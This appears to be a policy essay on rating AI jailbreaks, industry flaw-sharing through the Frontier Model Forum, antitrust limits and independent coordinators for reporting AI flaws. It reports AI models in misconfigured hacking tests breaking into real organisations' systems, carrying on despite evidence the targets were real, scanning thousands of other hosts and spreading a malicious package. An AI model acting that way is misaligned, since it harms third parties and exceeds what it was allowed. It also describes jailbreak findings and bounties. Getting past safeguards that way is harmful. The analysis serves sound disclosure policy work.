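In FAR.AI's July tests, 1,500 attacks on each model produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model is known to have been restricted as a result. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection was reasonable, since FAR.AI's definition of "universal" measures breadth and not capability gain. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 in much the same way.

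### Who should write the scale

Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing a product for 18 days over a jailbreak. On Anthropic's account of the facts, that jailbreak scores 0 on the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses the company of "not-so-quietly bidding" to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most. Amazon's involvement offers some protection against a scale designed to clear Anthropic, since Amazon had reported the flaw. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, and all of them would benefit from a scale that makes most jailbreaks look harmless.

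Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give FAR.AI a standard to cite in disputes over severity, but this wouldn't help if the developer still made the final decision on each score.

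*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US legislation and oversight, objects more generally that a few powerful developers write their own safety standards. It proposes that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish a common hazard scale within six months, working with national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would be modelled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. It would rate models rather than jailbreaks, so officials would still need a way to judge a report like Amazon's.

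Anthropic replies that its scale is an early draft and that the government has already given feedback. It says it wants criticism from academics and civil society, and strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Some security specialists welcomed the draft. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, points out that many research papers measure a jailbreak only by how many blocked prompts it gets past, and predicts that the scale will make a jailbreak's real impact easier to understand.

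By early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, had released a revised scale as version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had worked on the framework.

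The Forum kept the four axes, with slightly different names, and scores each from 0 to 3. It puts capability gain and scope under "severity", and ease of deployment and discovery under "likelihood". A jailbreak gets the top score for gain if it makes a model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. For Fable 5, that would mean performing like an unrestricted Mythos. Gain is also measured against what criminals can buy. A jailbroken model that can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic may score 0, because attackers can already pay someone to do that.

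Two changes address weaknesses in Anthropic's draft. Capability gain now sets a maximum for the overall rating as well as a minimum, so competitors should find it harder to make a minor jailbreak look serious by publishing it. The Forum also stresses that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers can ignore it. They should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

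Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, and no government is known to have adopted either version. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, is not a member.

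## Private sharing among competitors: the Frontier Model Forum and a shared contractor

The Frontier Model Forum also runs a private channel where members can tell each other about flaws. Customers never hear about these reports, so a company can't win customers by reporting a competitor's jailbreak there. Reports made through the channel should therefore serve safety more than competition. The channel had existed for over a year when Amazon, a member, told US officials about a flaw in another member's model. That same summer, four members had to decide when to admit to the same accident.

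### The March 2025 agreement

All of the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as narrow, aimed at risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from
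- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own.

Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, confidential and open only to its six members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, such as improving safeguards, planning tests and repairing weaknesses in members' own systems. The list doesn't include advertising or telling a regulator about a competitor.

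This rule is sensible because it lets a member that hears of a competitor's jailbreak use the information to protect its own users, but not in a sales pitch. It applies only to companies that receive information through the Forum, so a company that finds a flaw itself, as Amazon did, can still share it with anyone.

In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was crediting the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies.

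Outsiders can't check any of this. The Forum's announcements don give the number of reports, name a flaw that a member fixed as a result, or indicate which companies contributed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) noted that very few details about how the sharing worked were public, and later announcements added little. All six companies may report flaws every week, or one may do most of the reporting while the others only read the reports. The Forum has not described any rule to prevent such free riding, such as the one in Khouzani, Pham and Cid's proposal for a mediator.

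Some secrecy is necessary, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports and the average time to a fix without helping attackers. Google's Project Zero publishes these figures for software, broken down by company.

### What the agreement could have changed in June

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was the kind of flaw the agreement covers. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon reported it through the Forum as well as to Anthropic directly. Anthropic would have learned nothing new from a Forum report, but the other four members could have become involved. OpenAI, for example, could have tried "fix this code" on GPT-5.5 and told officials that the model found the same vulnerabilities. Officials would then have had a comparison from a company other than Anthropic, though six companies might not have done this in the two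 days between Fable 5's release and Amazon's first reported conversation with the government.

The agreement probably couldn't have stopped Amazon from talking to officials, and it shouldn't be able to, because a pact among six companies to hide dangerous flaws from the government would be indefensible. The Frontier Model Forum treats voluntary briefings to government agencies as a normal part of sharing information, although its examples seem to concern a developer's own models.

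Members could still agree that a company that finds a flaw in another member's model will tell that member first, allow a fixed number of days for a response, and only then go to officials, unless attackers are already using the flaw. The published descriptions of the agreement include no such timetable. They also don't assign anyone to judge severity, which was the main point in dispute over Fable 5. The Forum's rating framework came out months later.

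Four weeks before Fable 5's release, the Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The shutdown made that fear much easier to justify, because the government took a product off the market after hearing from a Forum member. The limits on permitted uses of shared information should protect a member that tells the others about the worst jailbreak of its own model, but the Forum hasn't explained what happens to a member that breaks those limits.

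### Four developers and one misconfigured test

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, tests how well AI models can hack. Its customers include several of the largest developers. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often cut off from the internet, and that it should do whatever is necessary to break into a target, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026 some of these environments had a live internet connection by mistake, and models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations.

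The public heard about this in stages. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, covers the first disclosures, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, covers the last:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems during tests |
| Late July | Irregular tells the affected developers |
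| End of July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| By August 7 | OpenAI and Meta confirm that their models were involved |
| August 7 | Irregular declines to say whether other customers were affected |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes a report on what went wrong |
| September 18 | Bloomberg reports Google's case, which Google confirms |

Anthropic gave the fullest account. In July, in a separate incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) summarises the three incidents it found:

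- Irregular had invented a company as a target, but a real website had the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where Claude used stolen credentials to get further in.
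- An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into a real company's application.

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment and a misunderstanding with Irregular. Its model had also attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional target, which is so similar to Anthropic's first incident that both models may have been doing the same exercise. Meta had heard about its case from Irregular and was investigating, according to *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* on the Romanian news site StartupCafe. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

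Irregular called the first three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and later confirmed that Google's case was part of it too. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that Irregular had made an error but said the models had made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Irregular's August report gave no total for attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said the report contained a lot of "marketing spin" and accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one.

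Irregular's silence on August 7 is harder to defend. Martin asked whether the three companies already named were the only ones affected, and a spokesperson said the investigation was still going on. If Irregular had told Google in late July, as it later indicated, it already knew of at least one more. A contractor may owe its customers confidentiality, but Irregular could have confirmed that without naming Google.

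It is unclear who discovered the problem. Anthropic says it searched its records because of the Hugging Face incident, while Meta learned of it from Irregular. Anthropic's search may have alerted Irregular, which then warned its other customers. If so, that search led to the discovery of the same accident at three competitors.

### Going first or last

Anthropic's early disclosure let it describe the accident in its own words, and its thorough review made Irregular's report look evasive. But a developer that admits more also gives reporters more to write about, and Anthropic itself supplied the most embarrassing details. The Blaze's article is about Irregular's failure to give a full account, yet much of it describes what Claude did, because Anthropic had published so much.

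By disclosing first, Anthropic also put pressure on competitors. Once it had named Irregular, reporters had reason to ask every other developer that used the contractor whether it had been affected too. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this, and leaving out the contractor's name would have made its account misleading. But a developer in the same position could disclose its own problem honestly in order to force a competitor to disclose with less preparation.

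OpenAI and Meta may have had the best timing, because they followed Anthropic so closely that they shared the attention, and they could point to a cause that was already public.

Google avoided the coverage in August, but the delay hurt it later. Constantin's headline was that Google "went last", and the news came six days after Anthropic's chief executive published a widely read essay on losing control of AI. Google may have needed the time to investigate or to contact the companies Gemini had broken into. But it didn't need an embargo for the usual reason, to allow time for a fix, because Irregular had said by August 7 that it had "no current open issues". Seven weeks is well within the 90-day deadline Google sets for other companies' software, but that deadline is for flaws that are still open.

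The staggered announcements also misled the public. Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment points to a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would have shown something about what AI can do. The supplier explanation was closer to the truth, but people had spent weeks discussing the other one. Meanwhile, members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their models down. One of its sponsors cited the break-ins as a reason to pass it that year.

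Constantin's account is a little too kind to the developers. Irregular's mistake explains how the models got out, but it doesn't explain why they kept going. In all four runs of Anthropic's first incident, Claude came across evidence that the company was real and carried on anyway. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't.

All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so they could have used it to share information and prepare a joint statement. It isn't known whether they did. A contractor's badly configured network doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of information the agreement covers, although the models' behaviour would probably count as a capability of concern. Irregular was the only party certain to know about all four cases, and it had little reason to propose a joint statement that would have featured its own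 mistake prominently. It also depends on the developers for its income, so it is poorly placed to act as a neutral coordinator.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to share

A joint statement would have required four competitors to agree on what to publish and when, and their lawyers might have objected. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts use one of two approaches:

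1. Some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or simply to limit what they produce.
2. For most other agreements, including genuine joint projects, courts apply the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Telling a competitor about a jailbreak usually raises little antitrust concern, because it doesn't restrict anyone's prices or products. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The statement did not cover sharing information about prices, output, costs or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in AI models resemble such technical sharing, while discussions of model capabilities,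 release dates and the pace of development are closer to the legal limit.

The limit could matter even for a single flaw. Suppose two developers find that the same jailbreak works on both their models, and each is about to release a new version. They can probably tell each other about it, and each can decide on its own to delay. But if they agree that neither will release anything until both have a fix, they have made an agreement about output. That might well be responsible, but a court could still treat it as illegal.

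Safety is a limited defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that it couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is the most delicate in this respect because a developer that warns competitors about what its unreleased model can do also tells them about a future product. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it hasn't published those arrangements.

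Companies have also had less official guidance since the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models. He said it was something his team monitored, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). As Felstead points out, the possibility of an antitrust case can put companies off cooperating, even if they would win.

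### The proposed exemption

Two proposals for relaxing antitrust law were under discussion in September 2026, and press coverage often treated them as one. One, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, calls this a "narrow antitrust carveout". Most of the conduct it would protect is probably legal already, so it would be useful mainly for preventing lawsuits by private companies and states, which government guidance can't do.

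In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a broader agreement among frontier developers in democratic countries, covering safety standards and limits to the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. His proposal includes agreements to hold back products, which the Banks-Schiff proposal, as Bloomberg describes it, would not cover.

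OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said on September 15 that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the three companies didn't need a waiver. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety. Amodei might agree that no waiver was needed if the work consisted of sharing information and methods, but Lehane gave no details of it, according to the Greek news site Infocom.

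The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile to any exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the big developers were trying to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said Amodei's request should raise red flags and that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also argued that the leading developers' calls for safety could help them keep their lead and set the rules for everyone else. Gomez competes with those developers, so his warning deserves the same scrutiny as their calls for safety.

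The Justice Department was more open to a compromise. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said it was considering updating the 2014 guidance to cover AI, and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. No developer had requested a meeting by mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On October 7, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

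For reports of flaws, updated guidance looks like a better answer than a statutory exemption. The most common view among antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that AI companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. They were considering agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, which are much harder to justify than sharing a jailbreak. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Guidance is also easier to correct than a statute if companies start abusing it.

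The Banks-Schiff exemption had not become law by early December. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. At the start of December, members of Congress were still trying to add stricter chip export controls to the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It is uncertain whether the exemption will be in the final text.

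### Developers outside the Forum

Even without an exemption, a members-only channel could put other developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a member finds a jailbreak that works on most companies' models and reports it to the Forum. The members repair their models, and the finder then publishes the jailbreak. A developer outside the Forum learns of it at the same time as attackers, and for a while its model is the only one that still fails. Its users face a greater risk, and customers may conclude that the developer was careless even though it had no warning.

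Members can't share the Forum's information with outsiders. If a member heard about a jailbreak there and realised that Cohere's model probably had the same weakness, the member would seem to need permission before warning Cohere.

There are good reasons to keep the group small. A larger group would leak more easily, and a collection of jailbreaks would be dangerous if held by a developer with poor security. An early warning would be less helpful to people who have already downloaded an open-weight model. Small developers may also have little to contribute in return.

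The size of the members' advantage is unclear. FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, so membership had evidently not made Gemini hard to break. A developer's own spending on safeguards probably matters more than access to other companies' reports.

The greater risk to outsiders may come from shared standards. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can be released. The Forum's members already share information about flaws, test data and a framework for rating jailbreaks. If governments or large customers adopt the members' standards, developers outside the Forum will have to follow rules they had no part in writing and pass tests they may not have seen.

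Mondaq advises companies that collaborate on safety to consider whether they are excluding competitors, since that could itself create a legal problem. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May. That could bring in SpaceXAI but might not help smaller companies.

The Forum could address the most serious part of the problem without admitting new members. When members learn of a flaw that probably affects an outside developer, the Forum could send that developer details of that flaw early enough to prepare a fix, and keep the rest of its collection private. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it warned other companies about its Skeleton Key jailbreak. They included Mistral and Cohere, which are still not members of the Forum.

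## Independent coordinators for AI flaw reports

Only six companies can use the Frontier Model Forum's channel. Anyone else who finds a flaw has to approach each developer separately, under that developer's terms. People who find flaws in ordinary software can report them to a coordinator instead. Researchers have designed coordinators for AI too, and one new tool already sends AI reports to CERT/CC, the oldest software coordinator.

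### What developers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions shown only to accepted participants. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a winner had to find one prompt that made the model answer five such questions in a fresh chat without setting off its moderation system. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. OpenAI's separate public programme for safety problems excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026).

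Both biology programmes require a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's participants may say they belong to the programme, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a more open rule for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. The company aims to publish serious ones after 30 days and the rest after 45. Biology calls for more secrecy because instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after the jailbreak stops working. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't announce, months after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed.

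Neither agreement clearly lets a finder warn other developers. Yet Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which developers can tell each other about significant risks.

Anthropic's terms are looser for reports about cyberattacks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model, which pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the shutdown, since cyberattacks are hardly more dangerous than biological weapons.

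Even Anthropic's more open rules leave it unclear whether a finder may go to a government. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, asks finders to tell no third party until Anthropic has given written notice, though they may report similar flaws in other companies' services. Read literally, "third party" includes a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to let finders notify governments. That would protect the public from a developer that ignored a dangerous flaw, but it would also give a competitor written permission to go to officials about a flaw the developer was already fixing.

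The developer also decides how serious a report is. Anthropic grades biology jailbreaks with an internal rubric and makes awards at its sole discretion. OpenAI's test is clearer, because a prompt either gets all five answers or it doesn't, but OpenAI chose the questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing the rubrics and letting an independent expert hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

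Other developers may not answer a finder. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let people mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record could help someone prove negligence.

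Companies give other reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google, whose policy Piao and colleagues quote, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first argument works for rude language, but a jailbreak that helps a user make a chemical weapon could harm other people.

### The Hacktron researchers and OpenAI

OpenAI responded much better to a report of ordinary security flaws in July 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI's systems in less than 72 hours. On July 23 they found a flaw in how OpenAI's community forum, which runs on Discourse's software, handled certain image files. They tried to build a working attack with Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't make it reliable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model produced a working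 attack within hours.

The researchers obtained users' login tokens from the forum. Some of these tokens also opened ChatGPT accounts and accounts for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, because of a second flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system. One employee's Codex account had access to OpenAI's private code. The researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file there to prove they had access, and went no further.

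Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI and Discourse. OpenAI fixed its part in about 14 hours and paid a $6,500 bug bounty, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*.

Anthropic did not disclose a competitor's flaw in this case, though it may have benefited from the publicity for Opus 5. The researchers didn't work for Anthropic, and they also used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol extensively. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic knew about the attack. The press still treated it partly as a story about competition, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) is a typical headline.

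Hacktron had to report to two companies because OpenAI's bounty didn't cover the flaw in Discourse's software. That is simple enough, but reporting is much harder for someone whose jailbreak works on ten companies' models, and a coordinator is most useful in such cases.

### How CERT/CC coordinates software flaws

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its related guides describe what happens to a report of a software flaw:

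1. A finder fills in a form and asks for help. CERT/CC promises a response within three days.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the companies whose products have the flaw. They and the finder can discuss the case on its website, VINCE.
4. Each company checks whether the report is right about its own product and works on a fix.
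5. Someone gives the flaw a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* leaves this to the affected company if it is authorised to issue numbers. CERT/CC steps in if the company declines, or if it is unclear which of several companies should do it.
6. CERT/CC publishes a note about the flaw, normally 45 days after it first tried to contact the company. CERT/CC will negotiate over the date, and may publish earlier if there is strong evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

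CERT/CC's 45-day rule for publicizing vulnerabilities dates from November 2000, when the Defense Department funded the organization. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that the rule would apply whether or not a fix was ready. The 45 days start at the first attempt to contact a company, so the company can't delay publication by ignoring CERT/CC's messages.

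This arrangement would have avoided much of the argument between Google and Microsoft. A company that lets CERT/CC handle a flaw in a competitor's product no longer sets the disclosure deadline or decides whether to extend it. CERT/CC can prevent a company from hiding a flaw, but it cannot make the finder keep to the embargo, because it regards the finder as the owner of the information, free to disclose it at any time.

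### Three designs for AI

The three main designs for an AI flaw coordinator borrow from CERT/CC in different ways. The first is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which 34 authors proposed in 2025. Longpre and Appel summarise that proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The second, FLARE-AI, is a working tool released in July 2026 by a group that includes some of the same people. The third is a clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026.

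| | Disclosure Coordination Center | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Users and independent researchers | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Users and outside researchers, after an identity check |
| Who checks | The center sorts reports, and developers reproduce the flaws | Each recipient | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |
| Who is told | Every company that could help fix the flaw, and government agencies | Whoever the reporter chooses | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time |
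| When publication follows | After a delay that the center sets for sensitive flaws | When the reporter or a recipient decides | After a limited embargo that allows time for a fix |
| Who pays | Left open in Longpre and Appel's summary | Each recipient pays for its own checks | Participating developers pay for the bounties; running costs are left open |

The Disclosure Coordination Center is meant to help flaw reports reach the companies that need them. Even if a finder knows which models have a flaw, they can't know everyone who needs a warning, because other companies may have built those models into their products without telling the public. The center would pass each report to the companies that supplied the data, built the model, host it or use it in an app. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret and consider requests for more time.

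Longpre and Appel also want finders to use a standard form that records the system, the time, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the policy the model broke. For a bad answer, the form should also state how often the model gives such answers to relevant prompts. This would be a useful check on companies reporting flaws in competitors' models, because a company that got one shocking answer in a thousand attempts would have to disclose that rate.

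They also ask developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, since terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" can deter people from looking for flaws. This promise might not protect a competing developer, because it doesn't oblige a company to keep a competitor as a customer. Anthropic, for example, restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for commercial reasons.

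FLARE-AI takes care of the form and the delivery. In their survey of existing reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found forms with as few as seven fields and as many as 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI asks at least six questions and at most about 30, depending on the answers to three opening questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
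- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If so, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't send the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The tool then writes a report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests where to send it. If the reporter names a model, the suggestions include coordinators, AI incident databases and the model's developer. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report.

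Two CERT employees co-wrote FLARE-AI, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that the tool can send vulnerability reports directly into CERT/CC's procedure. A finder could therefore get a coordinator without anyone having to create a new one. But CERT/CC deals with vulnerabilities, while FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so CERT/CC might not act on a report that a chatbot encourages delusions. CERT/CC can also decline a case. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the tool with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

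Nobody checks a FLARE-AI report before it goes out. A competitor could anonymously send an exaggerated account to several developers and government agencies in one submission. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the tool if it lacks proper access controls. The recipients can find out whether the claim is false by testing it, but they won't know that the sender had something to gain.

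Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would do the most work itself. It would check the identity of everyone who reports, because the prompts can be dangerous. It would also rate each jailbreak on a scale that all the frontier developers helped write. Outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were really harmful. The clearinghouse would hold shared collections of jailbreaks that developers could use to train their classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish under their own name and collect a bounty.

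The coordinator would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Google's Project Zero does something similar for software. Such figures would make it harder for an AI company to draw attention to a competitor's jailbreaks while ignoring its own. Readers would need to interpret the figures carefully, though, since a model that more people test will have more jailbreaks on record.

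### The rules evaluators set for themselves

A finder can also commit in advance to rules for handling flaws, as Google did with its 90-day deadline. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which divides the flaws Transluce finds into two groups.

The first is security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Transluce generally tells the developer first, then publishes within 60 days unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

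Everything else, such as flattering users or handling a mental health crisis badly, counts as a behavioural flaw. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether the public is better off knowing at once. One argument for immediate publication is that it can help consumers choose safer products without helping attackers much.

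Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. As Transluce describes it, the requirement doesn't set a deadline, so another evaluator could presumably choose 30 days or 120. Because the policy is public, outsiders can still check whether the evaluator followed it.

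A developer that tests competitors' models could publish a similar policy with some changes. "Consumers should know which products are safer" is a reasonable argument from Transluce, which sells no chatbot. The same argument from OpenAI or Google would be hard to distinguish from advertising, so a developer ought to give advance notice of behavioural flaws as well.

Transluce may skip the advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy or has a record of retaliating against researchers. It may also accept a confidentiality agreement that overrides its usual rules in return for special access to a model, and then it promises only to follow the spirit of its own policy as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator with special access may therefore have less freedom to publish what it finds.

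### Amazon's report under the clearinghouse

If Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse had existed in June 2026, Amazon could have sent it the Fable 5 jailbreak on June 11 instead of raising it with officials.

The clearinghouse would have confirmed, probably within a day, that the request "fix this code" worked on Fable 5. It would then have tried the same request on other companies' models, including Amazon's, to find out which developers to notify. It should have got the same result on Amazon's test material as Anthropic did later, but the result would have been more credible coming from a body that sold no models. Specialists could then have tried the request on harder, unfamiliar software to see whether it gave access to Mythos's special abilities.

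The clearinghouse would then have faced an awkward decision. If GPT-5.5 reviews code for anyone who asks, the request doesn't bypass a safeguard, so it isn't a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The same behaviour would be a flaw in Fable 5 only because Anthropic had set stricter limits.

Next, the clearinghouse would have notified Anthropic and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Officials would still have learned of the jailbreak, possibly within days, but they would also have received a rating and a comparison. If the clearinghouse had used CERT/CC's 45-day embargo, counted from June 11, it would have ended on July 26. That would have been long enough, because Anthropic's new classifier was ready by the end of June.

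Amazon would have lost some of its freedom to use the report strategically, but not all of it:

| What a competitor might do | Effect of the clearinghouse |
|---|---|
| Exaggerate the severity | Largely prevented, because someone else does the rating |
| Keep quiet about its own model | Largely prevented, because the clearinghouse looks for every affected developer |
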